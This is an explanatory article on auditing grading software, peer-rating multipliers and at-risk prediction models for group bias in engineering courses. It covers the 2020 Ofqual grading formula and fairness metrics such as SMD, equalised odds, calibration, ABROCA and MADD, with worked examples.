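# Auditing grading, peer-rating and engagement algorithms for bias in engineering education

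## What these systems do and how bias gets into them

*Algorithmic Bias in Education*, a review of the evidence by Baker and Hawn, uses "algorithmic bias" to describe models that perform substantially better or worse for one group of students than for another. Universities use models to mark work, divide marks within project teams and identify students who may fail. An audit compares the models' results across groups. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as gender, ethnicity or socio-economic status, is called the protected attribute, whether or not the law protects it.

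An imagined second-year course in mechanical design has 120 students, 20 of them women, in teams of five. Each team hands in a design report. An automated grader, software that gives a mark or written feedback without a person marking the work first, takes in the report and the marking criteria and returns a mark out of 100 with comments. A developer can build one by training a statistical model on old reports and the marks lecturers gave them, or by sending the task, the criteria and the report to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and asking it for a mark. The second kind is called a language-model grader. *FairAIED* (Chinta, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of fairness in educational AI, mentions Graide and Top Marks AI as examples of automated graders. The lecturer may check a sample of the marks or release them all as they stand.

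The software then converts the team's mark into five individual marks. Each student rates the other four on their contribution, and the software divides each student's average rating by the team's average to get a multiplier. If the report earned 70 and a student's average rating is 3.6 against a team average of 4.0, her multiplier is 0.9 and her mark is 63. On this course the result goes straight into the gradebook, and the lecturer looks at it only if somebody complains.

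The learning platform, the website that holds the slides, quizzes and hand-in boxes, logs every click. Engagement analytics is software that uses records like these to infer attention, effort or risk of failing. Here it combines clicks, submission times and first-year grades into an at-risk prediction, an estimate of the chance that a student will fail, and flags everyone above 40%. A tutor gets the list and writes to the students on it. A flag can bring help to a student who needs it, but it can also lower a tutor's expectations of someone who was doing fine.

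### Routes by which bias enters

Baker and Hawn group the sources of bias by stage in a model's life, from data collection to classroom use. They argue that much of the bias arises outside training and that a better algorithm cannot fix it.

Baker and Hawn worry most about labels. A label is the past answer that training teaches a model to reproduce, such as the mark on an old report. Suppose lecturers on a design course have for years taken marks off for the English of students who grew up speaking another language, though the criteria cover only the engineering. A grader trained on those marks will do the same. It will also look accurate when its marks are compared with the lecturers' marks, which is the check most people would run. Baker and Hawn give the example of school violence. If staff write up Black students but not White students for the same behaviour, it becomes very hard to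 tell from those records whether a model works equally well for both. Labels that outsiders add later can also be wrong. In one study Baker and Hawn cite, American coders systematically misread Turkish students' emotions from their faces. The problem is clearest in peer rating, because teammates' opinions are the input and there is usually no other record of who did what.

Bias can also arise when a group has too few members in the data. Models are trained to be accurate on average, so a small group has little effect on the result. Baker and Hawn describe a model of college graduation built on more than 14,000 undergraduates, of whom 44 were Indigenous, and its performance for those 44 was very unstable. At the same proportion, the 120-student design course would probably have no Indigenous students. Essay scoring has a milder version of this problem. Chinta and colleagues report lower accuracy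 for people writing in a second language when native speakers wrote most of the training essays.

Deleting the gender column from a dataset does not remove gender, because other recorded variables, called proxies, can stand in for it. Chinta and colleagues cite an analysis in which a classifier identified applicants' gender and household income from their application essays alone. A design report, which also contains several thousand words of a student's writing, could reveal similar information. Some developers never delete the column. Baker and Hawn cite a survey of educational data-mining papers that used demographic data, about half of which used at least one demographic attribute as a predictor without using demographics to test the model. Such a model can in effect deduct, say, five points for belonging to a group, and doing so may raise its overall accuracy. Proxies do not always make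 bias worse, though. The quality of one school-dropout model differed only very slightly by race, and the reviewers suggest that the proxies for race among its predictors may be the reason.

Click counts can also be a poor measure of effort, even when they are accurate. A student who clicks on few pages may have lost interest, or she may have an evening job and download everything on Sunday to read on the bus. If paid work is more common among poorer students, the at-risk model will wrongly flag them more often, and the reason will not appear in the log. Self-reported measures have a similar weakness because confidence and culture affect how people answer.

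A model that works well in one setting can fail in another. A developer might train a model to identify at-risk students using data from a large online lecture course, then sell it to a department where students spend their days in a workshop, away from the platform. Training on data from several settings doesn't always fix this. Baker and Hawn cite detectors of student emotion that were trained on urban, rural and suburban students together and worked worse for all three groups than detectors trained on each group separately. A model can also fail when it is used for a new purpose. Baker and Hawn give the example of a model designed to spot disengagement so that a teacher can help, which a school then uses to assign participation grades.

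### England's 2020 exam grades

One of the best-documented cases comes from schools and involved no machine learning. When England's exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to grade students. For A levels, the exams at 18 that universities use for admission, schools supplied the grade each student would most likely have got and a ranking of the students in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of entries awarded the top grade, A*, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Ofqual therefore used a formula to set the results instead of awarding the teachers' grades directly.

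Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets the formula out. It ran school by school, subject by subject and grade by grade:

P = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or better. The value p is the share predicted for those students from national results and their exam scores at 16, and q is the same prediction for the 2020 class. The weight r is the share of students whose earlier scores were on file, using the lower of the figures for past students and the 2020 class. P is the share of the 2020 class who should get the grade or better.

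Ofqual's worked example has a class of 35. In past years, 42.7% of the school's students got a B or better. Based on the national pattern, the predicted share was 38.3% for those students and 43.7% for the new class, so the new class looked somewhat stronger. With r at 0.89, the adjusted share was 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5%. Grades were then assigned by applying the calculated percentages to the teachers' ranking. Students ranked 1 to 3 got an A*, those ranked 4 to 8 an A and those ranked 9 to 17 a B. The student ranked 35th got a U, which is a fail, because the formula put about 3% of the class below the lowest pass. Exam boards could then adjust grades to keep the national totals in line.

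Suppose that nobody at a school got an A* in physics in the years the algorithm used, and that the 2020 class looked no stronger on paper than the earlier ones. Then c is 0, q equals p, and P is 0. However good the school's best physicist is, she gets at most an A unless the national shift raises her grade.

Small classes escaped most of this because Ofqual judged that no statistical model could predict grades reliably for a handful of students. If a school's entry in a subject, averaged over present and past years, was five or fewer, the teachers' grades stood. If it was between five and 15, the teachers' grades counted in part. Since teachers had been generous, small classes did well, and independent (private) schools had more of them. In Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), about 8% of A-level entries at independent schools were in classes small enough to keep the teachers'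 grades, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges, the large state institutions for 16- to 18-year-olds. Under the formula, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, from 43.9% to 48.6%. It rose by 2.0 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state secondary schools, and by 0.3 points across sixth-form and further-education colleges. Ofqual attributed such differences mainly to small classes. The fully exempt entries are too few to explain the whole rise at independent schools, so the partly protected classes, or changes in who entered, must account for some of it.

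Ofqual found that the formula raised 1.6% of teacher grades at independent schools and lowered 33.8%, while at comprehensives it raised 2.9% and lowered 41.2%. Private-school students had an advantage because the formula lowered their grades less often, but it raised very few of them. Accounts of the episode often overstate what happened. Baker and Hawn, for example, write that students in smaller independent schools got grades even better than their teachers had predicted, which does not fit these figures.

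On 17 August, four days after the formula's grades came out, Ofqual announced that every student would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. For 97.8% of A-level entries, that was the teacher's grade. Ofqual acknowledged in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) that the approach "did not command public confidence". The report also records a public apology by Roger Taylor, who had chaired its board.

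### A gap and a bias

A gap is a difference in results between groups. Bias, for an audit, is a difference in how a system treats students whose work or prospects are the same. Suppose an automated grader gives men's reports on a solo assignment an average of 64 and women's an average of 68, a raw gap of four marks. If markers who do not know whose work they are reading also put the women four marks ahead, the software has not added to the gap, but if they put the two groups level, it has added all four marks. The blinded markers' mark is the reference mark, and the difference in the grader's marks between men and women with the same reference mark is the conditional gap. A conditional gap can exist even when the raw gap is zero, for example if women write better reports than men but get the same marks. The reference mark can itself be unfair, so the problem of labels applies here too.

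Because nobody had sat the 2020 exams, Ofqual had no reference mark and instead compared gaps between groups of students across years. In the regulator's full study, *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, Lee, Stringer and Zanini (2020) compared the 2020 differences by gender, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs and poverty with those of 2018 and 2019, both with and without adjusting for earlier attainment. They found "no evidence" that either the calculated or the final grades were systematically biased against protected or disadvantaged groups.

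That answer is sound, but it addresses a narrow question. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) points out that the regulators' checks were based on the premise that gaps between groups should not widen, although the past school results used in the formula already contained such gaps. A formula that exactly reproduced every old inequality would pass these checks. A formula could also pass if it gave too low a grade to the able physics student at the school with no A* on record, as long as the averages for her gender and income group stayed the same.

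The choice of comparison changes the answer, as the figures in Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) make clear. It divides students into thirds by a neighbourhood index of deprivation. Subtracting the poorest third's results from the richest third's gives these gaps, in percentage points:

| Share of entries at | 2019 exams | 2020 teacher grades | 2020 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or above | 7.58 | 8.37 | 7.32 |
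| C or above | 7.65 | 4.28 | 6.36 |

The formula narrowed the gap at both grades compared with the 2019 exams, but compared with the teachers' grades it narrowed the gap at A and widened it by two points at C. The regulator could correctly cite the first comparison, and a critic the second. Ofqual adds that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged students more, so some of the widening at C may be the removal of an earlier error. In *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a follow-up on students with large differences between their two sets of grades, Ofqual did not find that such differences were substantially more likely in particular groups, and accepted that there is no way to know which set was more accurate.

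### Why engineering is a hard case

England's regulator had more than 700,000 A-level entries to work with, but the design course has only 20 women. If four of them are going to fail, missing one instead of none raises the at-risk model's miss rate for women from zero to 25%. An ethnic minority with three members on the course is too small for a useful rate. Peer ratings are also hard to interpret. If the 20 women are spread over 24 teams, one to a team, each has only male teammates, so a low rating could reflect her work, her gender or just that team.

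Some engineering tasks also make bias hard to detect. Unlike a quiz on beam bending, which has right answers, a design report can succeed in many ways. Two experienced lecturers may differ over it by several marks, so a small bias is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement about the reference mark. Self-assessments are of limited help because, as Ibrahim and Hilal (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Inclusive Engineering Education*, women in engineering report lower confidence in their own ability than men despite comparable results.

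Little of the evidence comes from engineering. The documented cases that Baker and Hawn list concern dropout, course failure, essay scoring, spoken-language tests and emotion detection, but not peer ratings. Most of the studies they reviewed deal with race, nationality or gender, and most are American. In a chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee also find that the research concentrates on gender and race. Much less of it covers socio-economic status, which matters a good deal for any system that relies on click data. They also warn that privacy rules can stop researchers and developers from finding bias.

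Writing on engineering education tends to describe the risk of bias in general terms and rely on evidence from elsewhere. In a typical example, Ibrahim and Hilal warn that educational algorithms, including those used for grading, peer evaluations and engagement analytics, may perpetuate bias by gender, ethnicity or socio-economic status unless developers apply fairness techniques. They collected no primary data, and support the warning by citing Baker and Hawn's review, which is a reasonable source on essay scoring and dropout prediction but much less useful on teammates' ratings. They also claim that auditing leads to fairer assessment in digital learning, citing a review in the journal *Modern Pathology*.

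## Deciding what would count as bias

An auditor should choose the measure of bias before seeing any results. The same marks or flags can pass one test and fail another, so anyone who chooses afterwards can choose the test that gives the result they want. England's 2020 grading formula narrowed the gap between rich and poor areas or widened it, depending on the comparison.

The choice starts from what the software produces, because marks, flags and predicted probabilities each need their own measures.

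### Marks

Write M for the software's mark and H for the reference mark. The raw gap between women and men is then:

raw gap = average M for women − average M for men

The raw gap needs no reference marks, so a department can compute it for any system, including the multipliers from teammates' ratings, on the day the results come out. A large raw gap is a reason to look further, but it can't establish bias by itself.

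The conditional gap at a reference mark of h is:

conditional gap = average M for women with H = h − average M for men with H = h

This is the natural measure for an automated grader, since people can mark the same reports blind. It rarely works for teammates' ratings, which usually have no reference mark. With 20 women on the design course there will be very few at any one value of h, so an analyst would normally fit one equation to all the students:

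M = a + b × H + c × W

Here W is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the fitted value of c is the conditional gap in marks. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) uses a related measure. It calculates how much more of the variation in the software's error, M − H, a regression explains when it includes the student's demographic group as well as the human mark. The result is a share of variance, which has no sign, so an auditor still has to check which group the error disadvantages.

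Noise in the reference marks can create a conditional gap even when the grader is unbiased. Suppose the women's reports have an average quality of 65 and the men's 60, and a perfect grader gives every report the mark it deserves. Suppose also that a fifth of the variation in human marks within each group is noise. For reports with a human mark of 70, the true quality is then, on average, a fifth of the way back towards the writer's group average, at 69 for women and 68 for men. The perfect grader's marks match these averages, so the audit wrongly shows a bias of one mark in favour of women. If a second person marks some of the reports, the analyst can estimate the noise and correct for it.

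Testing companies mostly use a third measure, the standardised mean difference (SMD) between machine and human marks within one group, g:

SMD = (average M in g − average H in g) ÷ standard deviation of marks in g

Suppose the grading software gives the women an average of 66, the blinded markers give them 68, and the standard deviation is 10. The women's standardised mean difference (SMD) is then −0.20, meaning the software marks them a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the blinded markers do. The SMD suits software whose marks replace a person's, because it shows how much each group gains or loses from the change.

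The usual warning level for the standardized mean difference (SMD) is 0.10 in either direction for any group. It comes from Williamson, Xi and Breyer's 2012 framework for evaluating automated scoring. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists the framework's four checks. Besides computing the SMD, an evaluator should compare groups on how closely machine and human marks are associated, how reliable the machine marks are, and how well they predict a second human rating or some outside criterion. According to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a review of the field, people typically run or report only the SMD.

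A similar limit, 0.15, applies to all test-takers together and is easy to confuse with the 0.10. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, trace it to the same 2012 framework. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes its use in state tests, where software and human markers together scored 9.7 million answers. Both limits are rules of thumb. On a course with a standard deviation of 10 marks, an SMD of 0.10 is one mark, which matters mainly to students near a grade boundary.

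Applying the 0.10 limit to each group separately can mislead. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, trained a small language model to score American school essays and computed the SMD for five racial and ethnic groups. The values ran from 0.146 for White students to 0.178 for a mixed "Others" group. All five exceed the limit but differ by at most about 0.03, so the model scored every group too high by similar amounts. It is worse when the limit hides a large difference between groups. A grader with an SMD of +0.09 for men and −0.09 for women passes for both groups, even though their SMDs differ by 0.18. An audit for bias should therefore report the difference between the groups' SMDs as well as each group's value.

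The SMD and the conditional gap can also disagree. Automated graders trained to minimise error tend to pull marks towards the middle. Suppose a grader gives every report 60 plus four-fifths of its distance from 60. Women whose reports average 65 then get an average mark of 64, an SMD of −0.10, while men whose reports average 60 still average 60. The conditional gap is zero, because a man and a woman with equally good reports get the same mark. Women lose marks on average because the grader under-marks reports above 60, whoever wrote them, and women wrote more of those. Both numbers belong in the audit because the SMD shows which group loses marks, and the conditional gap shows whether the loss depends on the group once quality is equal.

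An SMD near zero only means that the averages agree. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with an SMD of 0.01 on which the automated marks predicted the true scores poorly. None of these measures can detect a fault in the task itself. Hao and colleagues warn that consistency between machine and human marks across groups differs from the fairness of a test, which concerns whether scores mean the same for everyone. If a design brief assumes that students have taken an engine apart at home, the assignment will be unfair even if the grader agrees perfectly with its human markers.

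### Flags

A flag is either right or wrong, so the measures for flags are based on counts. Suppose groups A and B have 100 students each, and 40 students in A and 20 in B will fail the course, giving base rates of 40% and 20%. In both groups, the at-risk model flags 75% of the students who will fail (its true-positive rate) and 20% of those who will pass (its false-positive rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
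|---|---|---|
| Fail, with a flag | 30 | 15 |
| Fail, no flag | 10 | 5 |
| Pass, with a flag | 12 | 16 |
| Pass, no flag | 48 | 64 |
| All flags | 42 | 31 |

In the formulas below, P(flag | A) is the share of group A that gets a flag, and P(flag | fail, A) is the share of group A's failing students who get one.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal flag rates:

P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

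The model fails this test, with 42% against 31%. Chinta and colleagues include a small tolerance in the condition, since exact equality almost never happens. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the test well suited to admissions and hiring, where the law or the institution may want equal proportions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe two faults in using it for predictions. A model could choose carefully in group A and more or less at random in group B and still pass, as long as the percentages matched. And a perfect model would fail, because it would flag 40 students in A and 20 in B.

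Equal opportunity requires that students who will fail have the same chance of a flag:

P(flag | fail, A) = P(flag | fail, B)

This condition holds here, at 75% in each group. Hardt and colleagues had loans in mind, where the condition gives people who would repay an equal chance of getting one, whatever their group. An at-risk flag predicts a bad outcome, but being flagged may benefit the student, so the condition suits a flag that brings an offer of help. If the flag is a burden, the students to protect are those who will pass, and the matching condition is an equal false-positive rate, which Chinta and colleagues call predictive equality.

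Equalised odds requires both at once:

P(flag | fail, A) = P(flag | fail, B) and P(flag | pass, A) = P(flag | pass, B)

The model meets this too, with 75% and 20% in each group. The condition suits flags that can help some students and hurt others, and a perfect model always satisfies it. Hardt and colleagues also like that it gives developers a reason to collect better data on any group for which the model predicts badly, since accuracy on everybody else can't make up for those errors.

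Predictive parity starts from the flag and works back to the outcome:

P(fail | flag, A) = P(fail | flag, B)

Predictive parity fails because 71% of the flags in group A are right (30 of 42), compared with 48% in group B (15 of 31). Predictive parity matters to a tutor who sees only a list of flagged names. The tutor would be wrong to treat those names alike, since more than half of the flags in group B are false alarms.

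Calibration is the equivalent for probabilities. For every risk score s:

P(fail | score s, A) = P(fail | score s, B) = s

If a score is calibrated, 30% of the students with a predicted risk of 30% should fail in each group. This criterion suits a system that shows tutors the percentage itself. Chouldechova uses a looser version, in which students with the same score must fail at the same rate in both groups, but that rate need not equal the score. She also points out that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a cut-off. For example, most of group A's flagged students might have risks around 80% and most of group B's around 45%. Even if all these predictions were accurate, a larger share of group A's flagged students would fail.

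### Why the criteria conflict

No amount of better programming would have let this imperfect model pass every test. Demographic parity is the simplest case. If p is the group's base rate, then:

flag rate = p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

When the two groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates, their flag rates differ by the difference in base rates times the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. In the example, this is 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11, which accounts for the eleven extra flags in group A. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the model flags passing students as often as failing ones, which would make it useless. A department could equalize the flag rates by flagging eleven more students in group B, but only five of B's failing students are unflagged, so at least six of the new flags would go to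 students who will pass.

For predictive parity Chouldechova derives an equation that ties the quantities together. With PPV for the share of flags that are right, it reads:

false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × true-positive rate

For group A this gives (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (12 ÷ 30) × 0.75 = 0.20, and for group B (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (16 ÷ 15) × 0.75 = 0.20, as expected. Now suppose flags must be right 71% of the time in group B as well, and the model must still catch 75% of that group's failing students. Group B's false-positive rate would then have to be 7.5%, or six of its 80 passing students. A passing student in group A would be nearly three times as likely to get a false flag as one in group B. With flags equally accurate in both groups, the false-positive rates could be equal only if the model caught a different share of failing students in each group.

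Chouldechova worked this out in response to a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that a high-risk label was right equally often for both groups. Both findings were correct, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended, and an imperfect score cannot meet both standards when base rates differ that much.

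The same arithmetic applies within a single group when its base rate changes. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) takes a table of predictions for women on parole, doubles the number who get rearrested and keeps both error rates at 40%. The share of mistakes among the women predicted to succeed rises from 40% to 57%. Similarly, a department that makes its exam harder can expect a larger share of the students its model doesn't flag to fail, even if the model's error rates haven't changed.

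Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding theorem for probabilities. They combined calibration with two balance conditions, which require groups to have the same average score among students who fail and the same average score among students who pass. Balance extends equalised odds to scores without a cut-off. They proved that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

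The reason fits in a few lines. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of students who fail, since ten students at 30% contain three failures. Let y be the average score of the group's failing students and x the average score of its passing students. Then:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If 40% of students fail in group A and 20% fail in group B, calibrated risk scores must average 40% in A and 20% in B. If failing students average a risk of 60% in both groups, passing students must then average 27% in A and 10% in B. With these unequal failure rates, the averages for failing students and for passing students can both match across groups only if prediction is perfect, so that every failing student is scored 100% and every passing student 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately satisfying all three conditions, calibration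 and the two matching averages, requires nearly equal failure rates or nearly perfect prediction. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a tutor who estimates risks by intuition faces the same limit.

### Risk scores at every cut-off

A department may lower its cut-off from 40% this year to 30% next year, and a developer may not know which cut-off a customer will choose. Some measures therefore cover all cut-offs at once. They are based on the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every cut-off. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen failing student a higher risk than a randomly chosen passing one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the model gives every failing student a higher risk than every passing one.

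AUC gap = AUC in group A − AUC in group B

The AUC gap is a reasonable first comparison for anyone choosing between at-risk models, but it can hide a good deal. Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, explain that when the two groups' curves cross, the model is better for one group at some cut-offs and better for the other elsewhere, and the differences cancel. ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, removes the cancelling by adding up the size of the difference whatever its direction:

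ABROCA = ∫ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt, for t from 0 to 1

Here t is the false-positive rate and ROC_A(t) is group A's true-positive rate at t. If A's curve runs 0.10 above B's over the left half of the graph and 0.10 below it over the right half, the AUC gap is zero but ABROCA is 0.10. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) gives ABROCA's maximum as 0.5, which is correct as long as the model does no worse than guessing for either group. Chance alone raises ABROCA in small samples.

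ABROCA can miss bias in which students a model flags, because ROC curves depend only on how the model ranks students within each group. If a model adds ten percentage points to the risk of everyone in group B, the order within B stays the same, so neither the curve nor ABROCA changes. But at a shared cut-off of 40%, the model will now flag more of B's passing students. ABROCA is therefore suited to comparing models before anyone has chosen a cut-off. Once there is a cut-off, the auditor still has to check the error rates at that point.

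The Model Absolute Density Distance, or MADD, would catch the ten points. It compares how the scores of the two groups spread out. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow bands, and write a for the share of group A in a band and b for the share of group B in it:

MADD = sum of |a − b| over all bands

Suppose, for simplicity, that scores fall into three bands. In group A, 50% of students have low scores, 30% middling and 20% high, while in group B the shares are 70%, 20% and 10%. MADD is then 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 2, when no band contains students from both groups. MADD ignores outcomes, so a department can compute it in the second week of term, before anyone has failed. Ignoring outcomes also gives it the weakness of demographic parity, and Borchers and Baker class it as a measure of that kind. A perfect model for the two groups in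 the example, giving 1 to every student who will fail and 0 to the rest, would also have a MADD of 0.4.

### Would the score change if only the group changed?

All the measures so far are statistical comparisons of groups. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, describes two other ways of thinking about fairness in education. One asks that similar students get similar predictions, which requires an agreed measure of similarity. The other is causal, and asks what would happen to one student's score if she belonged to a different group:

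score(student, if in group A) = score(same student, if in group B)

A statistical audit can't answer this. Hardt and colleagues prove that any test using only outcomes, groups and predictions will sometimes fail to distinguish situations that people would judge differently. For example, two at-risk models could both produce exactly the table above. One uses missed lab sessions, which cause students to fail. The other uses postcodes, which reveal a student's group and predict failure only because one group fails more often. Most people would object only to the model that uses postcodes, but the audit would give both models the same result.

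For a language-model grader, the causal question is easy to test. An auditor can submit the same report under different names and compare the marks, because changing the name leaves the work unchanged. At-risk models are much harder to test. A student's poverty may affect her job, her commute and her internet connection, and through them her clicks. If the auditor changes only the poverty column, a model that doesn't use that column will pass automatically. To also change everything that poverty affects, someone must first specify what those effects are and how large they are.

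*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* tries the second approach on several public datasets. On Open University data, a model that used disability, the protected attribute, had a MADD of 0.59. Leaving disability out lowered the MADD to 0.32, and a model built to satisfy the causal condition reached 0.28. The paper takes the small difference between the last two values as a sign that disability has only a weak causal link to students' final results. That interpretation depends on the causal model being correct, which the data can't fully confirm.

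### Choosing by who is harmed

The criteria conflict, so a department has to decide which errors it most wants to spread evenly. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the decision needs people who know what happens to students after the software assesses them.

Suppose a flag leads to a friendly email and an hour with a tutor, and nobody else sees it. A false flag then does very little harm to a passing student, while a missed flag may mean that a failing student loses the year. The harm falls on students who fail without being offered help, and equal opportunity is the condition that spreads it evenly across groups. In the example, the model misses a quarter of the failing students in each group. Tutors might reasonably accept a lower cut-off and more false flags in order to miss fewer of them.

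If the flag stays on the student's record, a project supervisor can see it, or an adviser can use it to suggest an easier degree. The harm then falls on students who would have passed and now meet lower expectations, so the false-positive rate should be equal across groups. Many flags both help and harm, since the same email can help one student and insult another. Equalised odds is the sensible default for these flags. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) also favours equalised odds over demographic parity, calibration and predictive parity for predicting academic performance. It adds that the condition has limits and that its relation to equity and to people's own sense of fairness needs more study.

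Calibration deserves priority when a tutor reads the percentages and decides how to divide a fixed number of hours. If a predicted 50% turns out to be 70% in one group and 30% in another, the tutor will give hours to the wrong people. Predictive parity also matters, because tutors who find that flags in group B are usually wrong may stop acting on them, and B's 15 correctly flagged students would lose their help.

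In marking, the harm is a lost mark, which any student can suffer. The main measure is the conditional gap, reported alongside the difference in SMDs to show what each group has lost. Assignments with a pass mark need a further check. If the pass mark is 40, losing two marks at 41 can be far worse than losing two at 65. For a pass-fail assignment, the auditor can take all the students whose work the blinded markers passed and compare how often the software passes them in each group. This tests for equal opportunity as Hardt and colleagues define it, with a pass as the benefit.

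### When the base rates are themselves unfair

Every condition that matches error rates takes the outcomes as given. Critics object that this leaves the largest inequality out of the audit. Suppose 40% of group A fail and 20% of group B, perhaps because A's students work night shifts or came from schools without a physics teacher. A model can satisfy equalised odds exactly while the university continues to fail A's students at twice the rate of B's.

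There is a good reply to this when a flag brings help. The unequal failure rate is then a reason to send more help to group A, and equalised odds allows that, since A gets 42 flags and B gets 31. Demographic parity would work against this. Cutting A to 31 flags would remove eleven, and if those were typical of A's flags, about eight would belong to students who are going to fail. Auditing the model is separate from working out why so many of A's students fail, and addressing those failures calls for changes to teaching, timetables or funding. Publishing the base rates next to the error rates lets readers see both issues.

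The reply doesn't work when the recorded outcomes are wrong. Suppose lecturers marked eight of group A's 40 failing students too harshly, and those eight deserved to pass. The model flagged six of them, in line with its usual 75%, and the audit counts those six flags as correct. In fact, 68 of group A's students deserved to pass and the model flagged 18 of them, a false-positive rate of 26% against 20% in group B. The model therefore satisfies equalised odds only because the audit relies on the wrong outcomes. An audit can detect this only with better outcome data, for instance from blinded re-marking of the scripts near the pass mark.

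Unequal learning is difficult to distinguish from bias, even with a great deal of data. In *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models*, Stinar and Bosch analysed Texas state test results from a dataset covering more than five million students. They could not separate unequal learning from bias in the tests or the algorithms, and called this a "nearly insurmountable limitation".

The objection is strongest when a flag carries a penalty. If flagged students lose their place on a year in industry, group A loses 42 places and group B loses 31. Equal error rates do little for a student whose risk is high because of her school. The university could require equal flag rates and accept less accurate predictions, but it would do better not to attach a penalty to the flag.

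## Collecting group data and planning for small numbers

To measure bias, an auditor needs to know each student's group and have enough students in each group to distinguish a real gap from chance. Many departments start with neither. Marks and click logs are linked to student ID numbers, but the lecturer usually cannot see students' ethnicity or family income.

### Sources of group data

Universities commonly record gender and ethnicity at enrolment, so the auditor can start with the registrar's office. The registrar replaces each student number with a random code, in both the enrolment records and the file of marks. The auditor receives the codes, marks and groups but no names, and the registrar keeps the key that links codes to people. This method covers nearly everyone and takes none of the students' time, but the auditor can only use the categories on the enrolment form. Baker and Hawn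 object that such categories follow political distinctions, so that one label covers Japanese Americans, Cambodian Americans and Indian Americans.

Removing names protects students less on a small course. If a class has one female Indigenous student, anyone who knows the class can find her row and read her mark. Baker and Hawn list partial remedies, such as legal agreements on re-identification and systems that let researchers use a variable without viewing it. A department can do something similar by sending its analysis script to the registrar, who runs it and returns only the group results.

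The alternative is to ask the students. In *Algorithmic Fairness Audit of an AI Tool for Student Assessment*, Carú and Calderón (2026) asked students on an industrial engineering course in Chile about their gender, ethnic identity and weekly working hours. Students filled in the form while handing in their work and could skip questions. All 55 responded, compared with 42 for a separate opinion survey. Self-report can cover information the registrar doesn't hold, but when many students decline, those who answer may not represent the class. For example, students who think the grader treated them badly may not trust the form either. Including the form in the submission process also puts some pressure on students to answer. The answers are only partly anonymous, because a code must link them to the marks and a rare answer can identify a student. In the Chilean class, two of the six Indigenous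 students were the only members of their people.

Privacy rules limit both routes, and critics argue that this hides bias. *Awareness in Practice* (2019), a study of companies' access to data such as race and sex, opens with the line "Organizations cannot address demographic disparities that they cannot see." It found that the law requires some companies to collect such data and forbids others from doing so. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), based on interviews with 38 people who work in or near algorithmic fairness, found that practitioners often lack the group data they need to detect bias. Baker and Hawn add that many ethics boards treat demographic data as higher-risk, which gives researchers a reason to avoid studying bias. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid it, since publishing evidence of bias can bring criticism or a lawsuit.

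*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* does not recommend lowering barriers to demographic data across the board, and Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, warn that collecting more data on marginalised students can mean more surveillance of them. Lower barriers seem right for gender and ethnicity, because the university already holds the data and a coded audit exposes little more. New questions about money or family are harder to justify on a course too small for the answers to reveal anything. A department should therefore work out how large a gap it could detect before it asks them.

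The audit file should stay separate from the model. Some developers add demographic variables as predictors to make a model fairer, but *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* calls this "a Questionable Choice" in its subtitle.

### Proxies for socio-economic status

Few universities know what their students' families earn, so they use a proxy. Each of the common ones misplaces some students:

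| Proxy | Poorer students it misses | Better-off students it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Free school meals | Those whose families never registered | In the US, pupils at schools that feed everyone free |
| Deprivation of the home area | Poor households in prosperous areas | Prosperous households in poor areas |
| First-generation status (neither parent has a degree) | Children of graduates on low incomes | Children of well-paid parents without degrees |
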